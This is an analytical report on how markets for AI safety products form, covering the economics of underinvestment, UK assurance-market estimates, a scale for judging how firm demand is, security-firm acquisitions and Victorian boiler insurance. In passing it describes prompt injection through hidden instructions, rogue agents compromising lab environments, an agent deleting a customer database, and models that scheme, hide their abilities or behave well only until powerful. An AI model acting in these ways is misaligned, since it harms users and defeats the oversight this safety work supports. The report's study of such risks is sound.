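# Creating Markets for AI Safety and Judging When They Are Mature

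## What is sold as AI safety, and why buyers pay for too little of it

AI safety products are tools and services that companies and non-profit groups sell to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems less likely to cause harm. Examples include software that monitors AI systems and insurance that pays out when they go wrong. A related term, AI assurance, means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. It is called third-party assurance when an outside firm does it. Customers include frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and the much larger number of businesses that use those models.

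People tend to buy too little safety when nobody makes them. A factory owner who fits a filter to the chimney pays the whole bill, but most of the benefit goes to the neighbours. AI developers are in the same position on a larger scale. Few laws yet require anyone to buy AI safety products, so sales depend largely on what each buyer expects to gain.

### The goods and the buyers

Six kinds of product recur in accounts of the trade.

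| Product | What the buyer gets | Some suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can break into a computer network | Irregular, Apollo Research |
| Red-teaming | Deliberate attacks on an AI system, to find its failures before an outsider does | Gray Swan |
| Agent monitoring | Software that watches AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and flags or stops harmful actions | Apollo Research |
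| Interpretability tools | Ways of looking inside a model to see how it arrives at an output | Goodfire |
| Audits | An outside examination of an AI system or of the company behind it | British Standards Institution |
| Insurance | Money when an AI system causes a loss that the policy covers | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla |

*The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026) identifies evaluations, red-teaming, agent monitoring and interpretability as fields where a product can make a profit and also make advanced AI safer, and adds computer security for AI companies. (Hobbhahn uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that can run research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer.) Hobbhahn has a stake in this view as the head of Apollo Research, which sells agent monitoring. The essay was published alongside the news that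 Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Audits cover more than tests of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes them as outside assessments of a leading developer's safety and security practices as a whole.

Frontier developers are the obvious customers, and they bring in outsiders even when no law requires it. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo, Goodfire and the non-profit tester METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this voluntary step but complained that it fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. But Hobbhahn warns that the handful of frontier developers may be too small a market to keep a safety company focused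 on its mission.

Businesses that deploy AI are a much larger group of potential buyers, but they have been more hesitant so far. According to *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, a March 2026 piece from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that works on AI policy, deployers buy little independent assurance, and monitoring after deployment is the service they request least. This is in tension with Hobbhahn's view that monitoring is the most promising safety product because so many firms will want it, which Hobbhahn admits nobody has yet verified in practice. Insurers also buy testing because they need a way to set premiums for a risk with no history. Philanthropies fund research that has no paying customer.

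Governments buy evaluations and publish the terms. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models, hired the research organisation Rethink Priorities UK to research and evaluate models' ability to hack and to act on their own. The award notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), gives the contract's value as £5 million, twice the initial estimate. The department scored bids 70 per cent on quality, 20 per cent on price and 10 per cent on social value. Eighteen organisations bid, thirteen of them small or medium-sized, which suggests that, at least for this kind of work, willing sellers are easier to find than buyers.

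The sums can be much smaller. In 2025 the European Commission opened a tender worth €9 million across six lots (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025). The non-profit FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The work consists of three years of risk modelling, test-building and red-teaming by three organisations and three subcontractors, according to FAR.AI staff in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). A notice to potential bidders, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, put that lot's budget at €1.8 million. If the final price was close to that, six organisations are sharing about €600,000 a year.

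### The claim that someone has to make the market

Hobbhahn argued in an early 2026 essay that "markets often need to be created". The essay describes a spectrum from possible demand to overdetermined demand. Demand is possible when people would pay for a product if it existed, but nobody sells it or nobody has yet paid. Demand is overdetermined when buyers have several independent reasons to buy, each sufficient alone. Hobbhahn places AI safety products much closer to possible demand, because their sellers are betting on particular future events. On this view, a founder could create the market now instead of waiting years for it to arise by default.

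Hobbhahn sells monitoring through Apollo, so he has an evident interest in believing this, and he lists motivated reasoning among the dangers of the enterprise. Not everyone agrees that the market needs help to arise. Still, there are economic reasons to expect weak demand that don't depend on Apollo's business plan. Cristian Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) sets out most of them for frontier developers. Trout also has an interest, as a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the research behind the article predates that job.

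### The developer's sum and society's sum

Suppose a developer worth $800 billion has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year.

The firm's own expected loss is much smaller. Damages above $800 billion would bankrupt the firm, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the other $4.2 trillion. Its expected loss is therefore at most $800 billion divided by 10,000, or $80 million a year.

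Now a vendor offers a safety measure that halves the risk and costs $200 million a year. It removes $250 million of expected harm, so society would gain $50 million. The firm would save at most $40 million and so lose at least $160 million, so it doesn't buy the measure. It would buy the same measure for $39 million, so the market provides some safety, but too little. Any measure that halves the risk and costs between $40 million and $250 million goes unsold, even though its benefit to society exceeds its cost.

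Two of the standard causes apply here. The first is that most of the harm is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction, so the buyer and seller leave it out of the price. In a small dispute, the people at risk might pay the firm to be careful, or bargain with it, but nobody can organise that bargain for the whole population of several countries. The law's usual answer is to make the firm pay damages afterwards. If the firm could pay them in full, it would value safety measures as society does. The second cause is that the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages it owes, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Trout describes this as victims and taxpayers in effect subsidising the risks that AI companies take. The problem is worse for smaller firms. A start-up worth $8 billion with the same power to do harm would value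 the same measure at $400,000.

Courts add a further discount. Say there is a 50 per cent chance that the firm escapes liability, perhaps because nobody can prove that it was careless or that its system caused the disaster. Its expected loss falls from $80 million to $40 million, and the safety measure is now worth $20 million to it. Society's figure has not moved. In general:

- value to society = cut in the yearly probability × total harm
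- value to the firm = cut in the yearly probability × chance of being held liable × the smaller of the harm and the firm's worth

With these numbers, the firm gains 16 per cent of the social benefit if courts always hold it liable and 8 per cent if they hold it liable half the time.

Competition also raises the cost of safety measures. Trout notes that the winner of the AI race may take most of a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and that start-ups spend capital fast while promising investors steep growth. If a safety measure delays a release by a month, the company pays the vendor's fee and loses any customers a rival gains in that month.

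Safety research, unlike an ordinary safety service, is close to a public good, because once a developer works out how to make models safer and the method spreads, rivals can use it without paying. Trout argues that this leads to chronic underinvestment, since each company bears the full cost of its research while competitors capture much of the benefit. If the example included three more developers, each running the same risk, and the method halved the risk at all four, the social value would rise to $1 billion a year, but the firm that would have to pay for the research would still value it at $40 million. A firm that hires someone to watch its own agents keeps most of the benefit, whereas new interpretability methods tend to spread to everybody, so the shortfall is probably larger for research than for services.

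Reputation is another thing that the whole industry shares. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned the public against nuclear power for a generation, in Trout's telling, and operators with clean records suffered with the rest. A comparable AI accident would hurt every developer. Each therefore gains when the others spend on safety, and each would rather the others did the spending. One might hope that the shared interest is strong enough to pay for safety if the firms could only agree to split the bill. The example gives some reason for doubt. Suppose the disaster would wipe a quarter off the value of each of the three rivals, all worth $800 billion. The safety measure is then worth $10 million a year to each rival, and the four firms together should be willing to pay $70 million, still well short of $200 million. (With a lower price or more firms the answer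 could change.)

Trout's last point is that the firm will probably underestimate the danger. People and young organisations systematically neglect dangers that are very unlikely but very severe, and the optimism of start-up culture makes this worse. Also, if several developers estimate the danger differently, the one most willing to race ahead is likely to have underestimated it, which economists call the winner's curse. A firm that puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 will value the safety measure at $4 million. The research Trout relies on concerns people and organisations in general, so applying it to AI developers is an inference, though a plausible one. A firm that underestimates a danger will buy too little safety even if the law makes it pay for all the harm it causes.

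The arithmetic above counts only the losses that a safety measure prevents, but many measures also make a product more attractive to customers. One reader replying to Hobbhahn's essay called this a "negative alignment tax". Some work on making AI do what people intend also makes it more reliable and easier to control, and customers pay for that. If the $200 million measure also brought in $170 million of extra profit from customers who want a dependable product, the firm would buy it, and the public would be protected for free. This is probably the best reason to think the shortfall varies between measures. Hobbhahn similarly distinguishes problems whose solutions are already in large-scale demand, such as models leaking a company's private information, from problems where that demand doesn't exist yet, such as making sure that an AI system a developer uses internally isn't scheming against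 its makers. The arithmetic applies most strongly to products that only guard against rare catastrophe.

### Buyers who cannot tell what they are buying

Information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows more about quality or risk than the other, holds back a wider group of customers. A bank that wants to monitor its AI agents cannot easily tell a good monitor from a bad one, so it will pay only what an average monitor is worth. That doesn't cover the cost of building an excellent one, so its maker lowers the quality or leaves the market. In the worked example, a developer would pay up to $40 million for a vendor's safety measure if it were sure the measure worked as promised, but values it at $10 million when it sees only a 1-in-4 chance of that.

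Evidence suggests that buyers are in this position. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Of these, 98 per cent were familiar with risk assessments but only 35 per cent with red-teaming, and 44 per cent felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK rules. DSIT also found no system in the UK for checking that assurance tools work, and cited a World Privacy Forum review in which more than 38 per cent of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics that could lead to harm. Buyers therefore sometimes have good reason to be cautious about such products.

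Outside testers also lack information. They need to see the model, its documentation and sometimes its training data, all of which the developer holds. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* reports that assurers often cannot get the access they need for a meaningful evaluation. Testers with poor access write weak reports, and after reading a few of these, customers have little reason to commission more.

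Griffin Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, summarises the coalition's explanation for low demand. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and had a colleague at the workshop behind the research. Many firms don't know what can go wrong with AI, or don't know that independent assurance exists. They also wait because regulation differs from place to place. Developers fear that outsiders will expose their secrets, and they have their own testing teams. A company that red-teams its models in-house is spending money on safety without buying outside assurance, so sales of that assurance understate what firms spend on safety. But in-house work cannot supply an independent opinion, and members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

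### Frontier Economics' estimate for the UK

DSIT paid for an attempt to put numbers on all this. The register Contracts Finder (2023) lists an AI assurance contract with the consultancy Frontier Economics for £159,725, running from November 2023 to March 2024, which fits the study that DSIT published that November. The consultants estimated the size of the UK market, interviewed people in and around it about whether supply and demand had reached their potential, and used economic theory to explain why they had not. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* names four barriers:

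- information asymmetries
- positive externalities, where a firm that pays for assurance creates benefits for others that it cannot charge for
- uncertainty about the AI market, which in DSIT's account includes doubt about how future rules will apply
- coordination failure, where everyone would gain from moving together and nobody gains from moving first

The consultants' list of four overlaps considerably with Trout's, even though the consultants studied ordinary commercial assurance and Trout wrote about catastrophe. Their list omits the neglect of rare disasters and judgment-proof firms, which can't pay for the harm they cause. This is roughly what one would expect, since a company worried about a biased hiring tool can usually pay for the damage.

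Frontier Economics put the market's contribution to the UK economy at £1.01 billion in gross value added (what firms produce minus what they buy from other firms), a figure the government uses for 2024. DSIT counts 524 suppliers with about 12,500 employees: 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists in AI assurance and 33 companies that do the work in-house. Specialists account for £0.36 billion of the total. Relative to the size of the economy, the UK market is larger than those of the United States, Germany and France. Even so, DSIT reports that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than suppliers now take in.

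There are two projections of the market's size in 2035. The lower one, £6.53 billion, assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, and Frontier Economics says it could reach that size even if many of the barriers persist. The higher one, £18.8 billion, comes from the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for raising the quality of outside assurance. This projection depends on the UK removing barriers to the widespread adoption of AI, which would mean more AI to check. Those barriers are not quite the same as the four barriers to assurance.

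To grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to the lower figure, the market would have to expand by about 18.5 per cent a year for eleven years. Reaching the higher one would take about 30.5 per cent a year. If the lower rate were off by five percentage points, the result would be about £4 billion (at 13.5 per cent) or £10 billion (at 23.5 per cent). There is also little past data to extrapolate from. DSIT supports its case for growth by comparing the 84 specialists with the 17 that an earlier government study had found, and some of that increase may come from a more thorough search. Demand for assurance also depends on the AI industry, which doesn't grow at anything like a steady rate. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* reports that the industry's value added rose from £5.8 billion in 2023 to £11.8 billion in 2024. The assurance estimate equals 17 per cent of the 2023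 figure and 9 per cent of the 2024 figure.

Official descriptions of the forecast have also moved away from its assumptions. The body of DSIT's report says the market could reach £6.53 billion with many barriers still in place, while the minister's foreword says it could exceed that figure "if action is taken". The accompanying press release, the UK government's *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, says the market is "set to grow six-fold". A separate forecast from July 2024, Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year*, puts the market at about the government's larger figure by 2030, five years sooner. WiredGov's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* still used that larger government figure in June 2026, provided the right conditions are created.

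The estimates establish that firms supplying AI assurance in the UK already add roughly a billion pounds a year to the economy by doing so, and that the specialist firms' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where checks are routine. The projections are useful for showing roughly how large the market will be if growth holds at a given rate. They cannot establish that growth will hold, or how much removing a particular barrier would add.

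The figures are also a poor guide to demand for the products that matter most in a catastrophe. The total includes consulting, training and help with procedures as well as technical testing, and it depends on how the sector is defined. The 2025 roadmap cites 524 companies in its foreword and 161 UK-based assurance firms a page later. The published figures don't separate bias audits of recruitment software from tests of whether a frontier model can help to make a weapon. A sector could reach £18.8 billion through sales of bias audits while hardly anyone outside government paid for the weapons tests.

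## Measuring how firm the demand for a safety product is

Sector-wide totals cannot show whether the buyers of one product would keep paying if their circumstances changed. Before building the product, a founder needs to know that and to guess how soon someone else would build it anyway.

### Four steps from possible to overdetermined

*The case for AGI safety products* names only the two ends of its spectrum, possible and overdetermined demand. Most safety products now on sale fall between them, so the scale below adds two middle steps. These steps are this report's working device and don't come from Hobbhahn.

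| Step | Who pays | What would end the purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Possible demand | Nobody yet, though some people say they would | There are none to end |
| Optional budget | Buyers with money for pilots, research or good causes | A budget cut or a new manager |
| Single force | Buyers who must, because of one law or one large customer | Repeal of the law, or loss of the customer |
| Overdetermined demand | Buyers with several independent reasons, each sufficient alone | The loss of all those reasons at once |

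Demand can be large without being firm. A law that forces ten thousand companies to buy a yearly audit creates a big market, but parliament could end it with one vote. Products can also skip steps, since the same law could take an audit from having no buyers to being compulsory.

### Striking out the reasons

To place a product on the scale:

1. Pick one kind of buyer and find the yearly price.
2. List that buyer's reasons to pay. The usual ones are losses it has already suffered, contracts in which its own customers insist on the product, an insurer's terms, the law, and its reputation.
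3. Put a rough yearly value on each reason.
4. Strike out the reasons one at a time, and check after each deletion whether the rest are still worth at least the price.
5. Go through the list again, keeping only one reason at a time.

Suppose a bank can buy software to monitor its AI agents for $170,000 a year. (All figures are invented.) It expects the software to prevent $90,000 of losses a year. One corporate customer, whose business earns the bank $400,000, insists on monitoring. The bank's insurer offers a $30,000 discount, and the bank values the gain to its reputation at $20,000. No law requires monitoring. These reasons add up to $540,000, so the bank buys the software. Without the customer's $400,000, they add up to $140,000, which is less than the price, so the bank cancels. Removing any other single reason doesn't change the decision, so this is demand from a single force.

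Now suppose a regulator starts to fine banks that don't monitor their agents, and the bank estimates its expected fine at $250,000 a year. The bank would still buy the product if either the contract were lost or the rule were repealed, so demand is overdetermined.

The procedure needs its last step because a purchase can survive the loss of any one reason without being overdetermined. For example, a buyer may have three reasons worth $100,000 each. Losing one leaves $200,000, which still covers the price, but losing two ends the purchase because no reason covers the price alone. If the reasons are worth w₁, w₂ and so on, and the price is p, the purchase survives the loss of reason i when the total minus wᵢ is at least p. Demand is overdetermined when at least two of the w's are each at least p.

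A cheaper product therefore has firmer demand. If the bank could add monitoring to an existing contract for $25,000, either the prevented losses or the insurer's discount alone would justify the purchase.

Reasons on the list often share a cause. A customer may insist on monitoring only because a law makes the customer responsible for its suppliers, in which case striking out the law also removes the contract clause. A reason to have safety is not always a reason to buy it from an outside vendor. If the bank's own engineers could do the monitoring to everyone's satisfaction, the vendor could lose the sale even though the bank's need for monitoring is firm.

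The procedure leaves out time. An estimate of how many years a product would take to appear without a deliberate effort to build the market is the sum of three waits: until buyers have a reason to pay, until somebody makes a product that works, and until sellers get it through buyers' purchasing departments. Protection for chatbots gives a rough benchmark. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2025 large security companies had bought at least three specialist start-ups and were selling the protection themselves. That took about three years, without anyone needing to organise the market. A market-maker can gain at most the time between when a product would appear unaided and when a deliberate effort could deliver it.

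### Sales, takeovers and funding rounds

The best public evidence of demand would be customers renewing at full price. Vendors rarely publish renewal data, so outsiders have to rely on revenue, customer lists, acquisitions and funding rounds, which differ considerably in what they can establish about demand.

A venture investor buys a share of profits that may come years later. Suppose investors think a company has a one-in-ten chance of someday being worth $12.5 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. If we ignore interest and the return they require, they should accept a valuation of $1.25 billion today, even if the company has no customers. Those odds are hypothetical, but Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, did raise $150 million at that valuation in February 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *AI Safety*, a survey from a firm that sells market research on the sector.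 A more extreme case in the same survey is Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that aims to build a safe form of very advanced AI. It reportedly raised about $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of about $32 billion, with no public product.

These sums measure what investors expect buyers to want. Investors may be right, and their money pays for engineers and salespeople who then look for customers. But a funding round can't count as one of the buyer's reasons in the procedure above, because no buyer has made a decision.

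Takeovers are somewhat better evidence, because the acquirer already has customers and can ask them what they need. The price is still partly a bet. F5, which sells software for securing and speeding up applications, bought the start-up CalypsoAI in September 2025. SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) reported that the price was more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised. Yet F5 expected the deal to be "immaterial" to its revenue. That revenue was $780 million in its latest quarter, so sales from the deal could be close to zero or several million dollars a year.

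### Five products in late 2026

The placings in this table follow from the evidence discussed below it. The numbers of years are rough judgments.

| Product | Place on the scale | Years to appear if nobody set out to build the market |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails against manipulated prompts | Overdetermined, though not for independent sellers | Already here |
| Agent monitoring | Upper end of optional budgets | Already here for ordinary security, perhaps 1 to 3 for monitors that look for scheming |
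| Red-teaming | Optional budgets | Already here for business software |
| Interpretability tools | Between possible demand and optional budgets | Perhaps 2 to 5 |
| Tests for deceptive behaviour | Lower end of optional budgets, with few buyers | 3 or more, and possibly never without a law or a costly incident |

Guardrails are filters that block harmful inputs to an AI model and harmful outputs from it. Their main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker takes control of a model by hiding instructions in text it will read, such as an email. Three researchers founded Lakera in 2021, and the security firm Check Point later bought it. Check Point (2025) said that Lakera sold such filters to Fortune 500 companies, but neither company named those customers in the announcement. In its 2025 results, Check Point reported a purchase price of about $190 million in cash. F5 (2025) reported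 that it turned CalypsoAI into two products, F5 AI Guardrails and F5 AI Red Team, within three weeks of announcing the purchase.

Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI, which closed in July 2025, was the largest of the three takeovers. Protect AI's products scan models for flaws, test them and protect them in use. RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025) reported that Protect AI's technology and staff would go into Prisma AIRS, the buyer's platform for AI security. The investment site Zacks put the price at $700 million. This figure is less certain than the other two prices because it does not come from either company.

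Prisma AIRS is the best evidence that customers are paying. It had more than 300 customers in June 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Palo Alto Networks Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. On Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives announced that by 1 September it had over 800 customers and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions). In November the company reported more than 1,000 customers and nearly $170 million, according to Alspach's *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (2026). The average customer therefore paid roughly $125,000 a year in September and $170,000 in November.

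These are one seller's own numbers, and the seller doesn't divide them between guardrails, red-teaming and agent security. Bundling also makes them harder to interpret. One payments company committed to spend a sum in the high seven figures on Prisma AIRS as part of a $53 million contract for many kinds of security, so it's hard to know what it would have paid for the AI part alone. The September figure was only about 1 per cent of the $9.1 billion that Palo Alto Networks earns each year from its newer security products.

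Still, guardrails pass the strike-out test easily. A company whose chatbot gives customer records to a stranger suffers the loss itself, may break data protection law, and has to explain the leak to its business customers. The price of guardrails is also falling towards that of an optional extra. The Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, part of an online directory of security tools, lists 17 such products, including filters that Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare offer within their cloud services. This is good for users but makes it harder for start-ups to sell their own guardrails. New Market Pitch interprets the three takeovers as a sign that early guardrails are becoming features of larger platforms. Anaconda's purchase of the guardrail firm Enkrypt AI in August 2026, reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance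 Platform* (2026), fits that interpretation.

Demand for agent monitoring has grown quickly. In early 2026 Hobbhahn had no proof of broad demand, and deployers rarely requested monitoring from outside assurers. The growth of Prisma AIRS suggests that many deployers were willing to pay for monitoring once a security company sold it as security. According to New Market Pitch, WitnessAI, a start-up that controls how staff and agents use AI, announced in January 2026 that its recurring revenue had grown by more than 500 per cent in a year. Without a starting figure, that could mean a rise from $200,000 to $1.2 million or from $5 million to $30 million.

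Investors are keen as well. On 3 September, Arghire (2026) reported in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* that HiddenLayer had raised $100 million to protect agents while they run. The same day, AIR Security announced $50 million for a firewall that inspects agents' add-ons for malicious instructions and excessive permissions (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Five weeks later, Rein Security raised $25 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*). The three rounds total $175 million, but they show investors' interest and don't measure how much customers want the products.

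Agent monitoring remains on the second step because most buyers seem to have one main reason for it, the fear that an agent will leak data or damage their systems. Nothing compels them to buy it, and a firm that trusts its agents, or gives them little access, can go without. Most of the products also look for attackers and for agents with too many permissions. An agent that stays within its permissions but works against its owner's wishes is harder to catch, and few customers have yet lost money to one.

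Red-teaming has two different sets of customers. Ordinary businesses use it to test their own applications, and get it alongside guardrails from sellers such as F5 and Check Point. Awareness was low when DSIT surveyed UK business leaders in 2024, and few firms appear to be under any obligation to buy. Frontier developers want it to test the models themselves. New Market Pitch reports that Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026 and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. Only three customers are named, and each employs people to attack models. If Gray Swan earned most of its revenue from one of the three, demand for its product would come from a single force, even though nothing compelled that customer to buy.

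The main evidence of demand for interpretability is Goodfire's valuation, which was used above as an example of what valuations can't show. Its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI is better evidence because it has a named counterparty, but one voluntary agreement is weak support for a company worth $1.25 billion. A manager who wants an AI system to behave well can test or monitor it, and needs a further reason to pay for interpretability tools. That reason will probably come when the tools find faults that cheaper methods miss. Firm demand therefore depends mostly on technical progress, so it is especially hard to estimate how many years it will take.

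Tests for deceptive behaviour in frontier models check, for example, whether a model hides its abilities or pursues a goal without its developers' knowledge. The known customers are a few developers and public bodies, and the non-profit groups that do such work also depend on philanthropy. Developers mostly buy these tests voluntarily. They may want to know the result, or to show regulators and the public that they tested. Without those two reasons there would be hardly any demand, because developers' ordinary customers don't make their contracts depend on such tests. People who worried about deception built this field before there was a paying market, so its existence is not evidence that commercial demand alone would have created it. The estimate of three years or more assumes a costly incident or a new law within about two years, then a year for sellers to respond.

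### The case that nobody needs to make the market

The record since early 2026 supports the view that demand for safety will develop without deliberate effort to create it. An agent that deletes a customer's database is a bad product (Hobbhahn mentions such an incident at the software company Replit), and a company that wants to sell agents has to fix it. One reader of his essay, who was also thinking of building monitors, suspected that "safety monitors" might be tools for making AI reliable enough to use commercially. If people would deploy less AI without monitors, then everyone who profits from AI deployment has a motive to pay for them, and that group is very large and wealthy.

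In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston similarly argues that companies can build on the internet because the cybersecurity industry, which Ralston puts at $300 billion, lets customers and regulators trust their systems, and that AI will need an equivalent. (Ralston runs a venture fund that invests in safety start-ups, including the insurer that employs Trout.) The reader who wrote of a "negative alignment tax" went further, arguing that firms that profit from safety work grow, train people and attract more capital, which makes the next safety product easier to build.

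Hobbhahn estimates that IT security is 5 to 10 per cent of the IT market. If safety took the same share of AI spending, businesses would spend $5 billion to $10 billion on safety products for every $100 billion they spent on AI. Even $5 billion would support dozens of companies the size of Prisma AIRS. Hobbhahn adds that the share could be much lower if AI turns out to be easy to align, or much higher if safety becomes the only thing holding back very capable systems.

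Many profit-seekers have entered the market. On 20 November 2026, the Agent Security Index listed 102 tools for securing AI agents, of which 42 were open source and 28 had a parent company or acquirer. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) described surging demand and quoted a reseller whose problem was telling start-ups of lasting use from those with one narrow feature.

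Palo Alto Networks is even using an acquisition to start work on a problem close to Hobbhahn's own. In November it agreed to pay $4.5 billion in shares for Applied Compute, which trains AI models for businesses. Chief executive Nikesh Arora said that incidents with rogue agents had shown how hard agents' behaviour is to predict, and that whoever trains a model should also "build AI that watches this AI". Ten months earlier, Hobbhahn had expected such a market to take years to appear unless someone created it. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for the monitoring of business agents.

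### Timing, expertise and other people's losses

On timing, Hobbhahn replies that the market tends to act after a loss, whereas the worst AI risks need prevention before the first one. Sales talk in 2026 supports the first claim. On the September call, Arora described the summer's rogue agents, which had "compromised environments at several frontier AI labs", as a wake-up call and presented his company's products as the remedy. But those incidents were survivable, and sellers had products ready. A market that takes a year to respond to a small failure may be quick enough if small failures reliably come before large ones. Hobbhahn's own essay offers some hope that they will, noting that "baby versions" of long-predicted problems, such as scheming, have turned up since late 2024. The timing argument is strongest for dangers that smaller failures would not precede, such as an AI system that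 behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

Hobbhahn also doubts that companies with no prior interest in the subject could build good tools, because the people who best understand the dangers of advanced AI work at non-profits and frontier developers. The evidence for this is weaker. Companies can buy expertise. Palo Alto Networks looked at nine providers before offering $4.5 billion for the one it liked best, and a security company could presumably also hire people who study scheming. But it would need a reason to hire them and the ability to recognise good work. A firm that has never thought about deceptive models is likely to hire people to deal with the attacks its customers already report. Hobbhahn's argument also favours companies like Apollo, whose main asset is this kind of knowledge, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight.

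The reply about other people's losses is the most persuasive of the three, and sales growth is weak evidence against it. Pindrop, which detects fake voices and prevents telephone fraud, passed $100 million in recurring revenue in 2025, according to New Market Pitch, but fake callers cost its customers money directly. Leaked records and deleted databases also cost the buyer directly. When most of the harm would fall on strangers, the buyer has few reasons to buy, and each is worth little to it. Trout explains why. More entrants would not help much, since they would all be competing for the same small sum.

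The reader who was considering building monitors proposed a useful check, which is to ask whether the project could equally well come from a team at an AI company that cares about safety only as much as making money requires. Guardrails clearly could, and so could a monitor that stops a coding agent from wiping a disk. It's much harder to imagine such a team paying an outsider to find out whether its newest model is scheming, especially when the answer might delay a release. Even Ralston, whose fund depends on safety being profitable, concedes that profit alone is unlikely to deal with existential threats from misaligned systems, and wants public investment and international cooperation for those.

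## How insurers built safety markets for boilers, electrical goods and nuclear power

An insurer saves money when a loss it covers doesn't happen, so it may pay for safety when its customer won't. Suppose an inspection costs $20 a year and prevents $30 of expected damage to a factory. An owner who underestimates the danger may skip it, but an insurer that covers the damage can expect to gain $10 by paying for the inspection.

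Insurance can also lead people to take more risk because someone else will bear the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout expects the most benefit where firms were already taking too little care, especially against catastrophes. Insurers did pay for safety in steam power, electrical goods and nuclear energy, but it is harder to establish how many accidents they prevented.

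### Steam boilers in Britain

Early steam engines ran at low pressure and seldom blew up. High-pressure boilers spread in the nineteenth century, often in the care of people who didn't understand them, some of whom put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* lists two recorded explosions in the first decade of the century, 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s, when 710 people died. Better record-keeping explains part of the rise. Most of the dead were working people, and some had no connection with the business using the boiler. When a boiler burst in a factory next to a school, the building fell on the playground and crushed eight children to death.

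Owners seldom paid for such harm. Few injured workers could afford to sue, and those who did lost if a colleague's carelessness had caused the accident. A boiler-maker told Parliament in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". But an explosion also wrecked the owner's mill, so owners had some reason to pay for prevention.

In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester whose inspectors checked members' boilers. It charged £2 to join and 30 shillings per boiler a year. It invited 635 steam users, and 271 enrolled. Fairbairn wanted to reduce explosions and also to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association paid members nothing if an inspected boiler burst, which discouraged others from joining. In 1859 the Steam Boiler Assurance Company began selling inspection and insurance together. The association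 objected that insurance would make owners careless, but it was losing business, and in 1864 it offered a financial guarantee of its own.

Many customers insured a boiler for a token sum, perhaps £100, mainly to get it inspected cheaply. The insurer stood to lose so little that it sometimes decided a visit wasn't worth the trouble.

Most boiler owners bought neither inspection nor insurance. An insurance manager estimated in 1870 that fewer than 20,000 of the 100,000 to 200,000 boilers in use were independently inspected. Insurers could not close a dangerous boiler, only refuse to renew its policy. Some owners kept using boilers that insurers had rejected, occasionally with disastrous results.

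The inspection and insurance companies nevertheless resisted bills that would have made inspection compulsory. Such a law might have brought them customers, but a government inspection service would have competed with them. In 1869, board members of one insurer went to London to lobby against a bill that would have put a government department in charge of inspection, and the companies helped to defeat several more bills in the 1880s. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 only set up official inquiries after explosions. Parliament did not require regular examination of factory boilers until 1901, 46 years after Fairbairn's association opened. Bartrip concludes that the association's inspection service almost certainly delayed government action.

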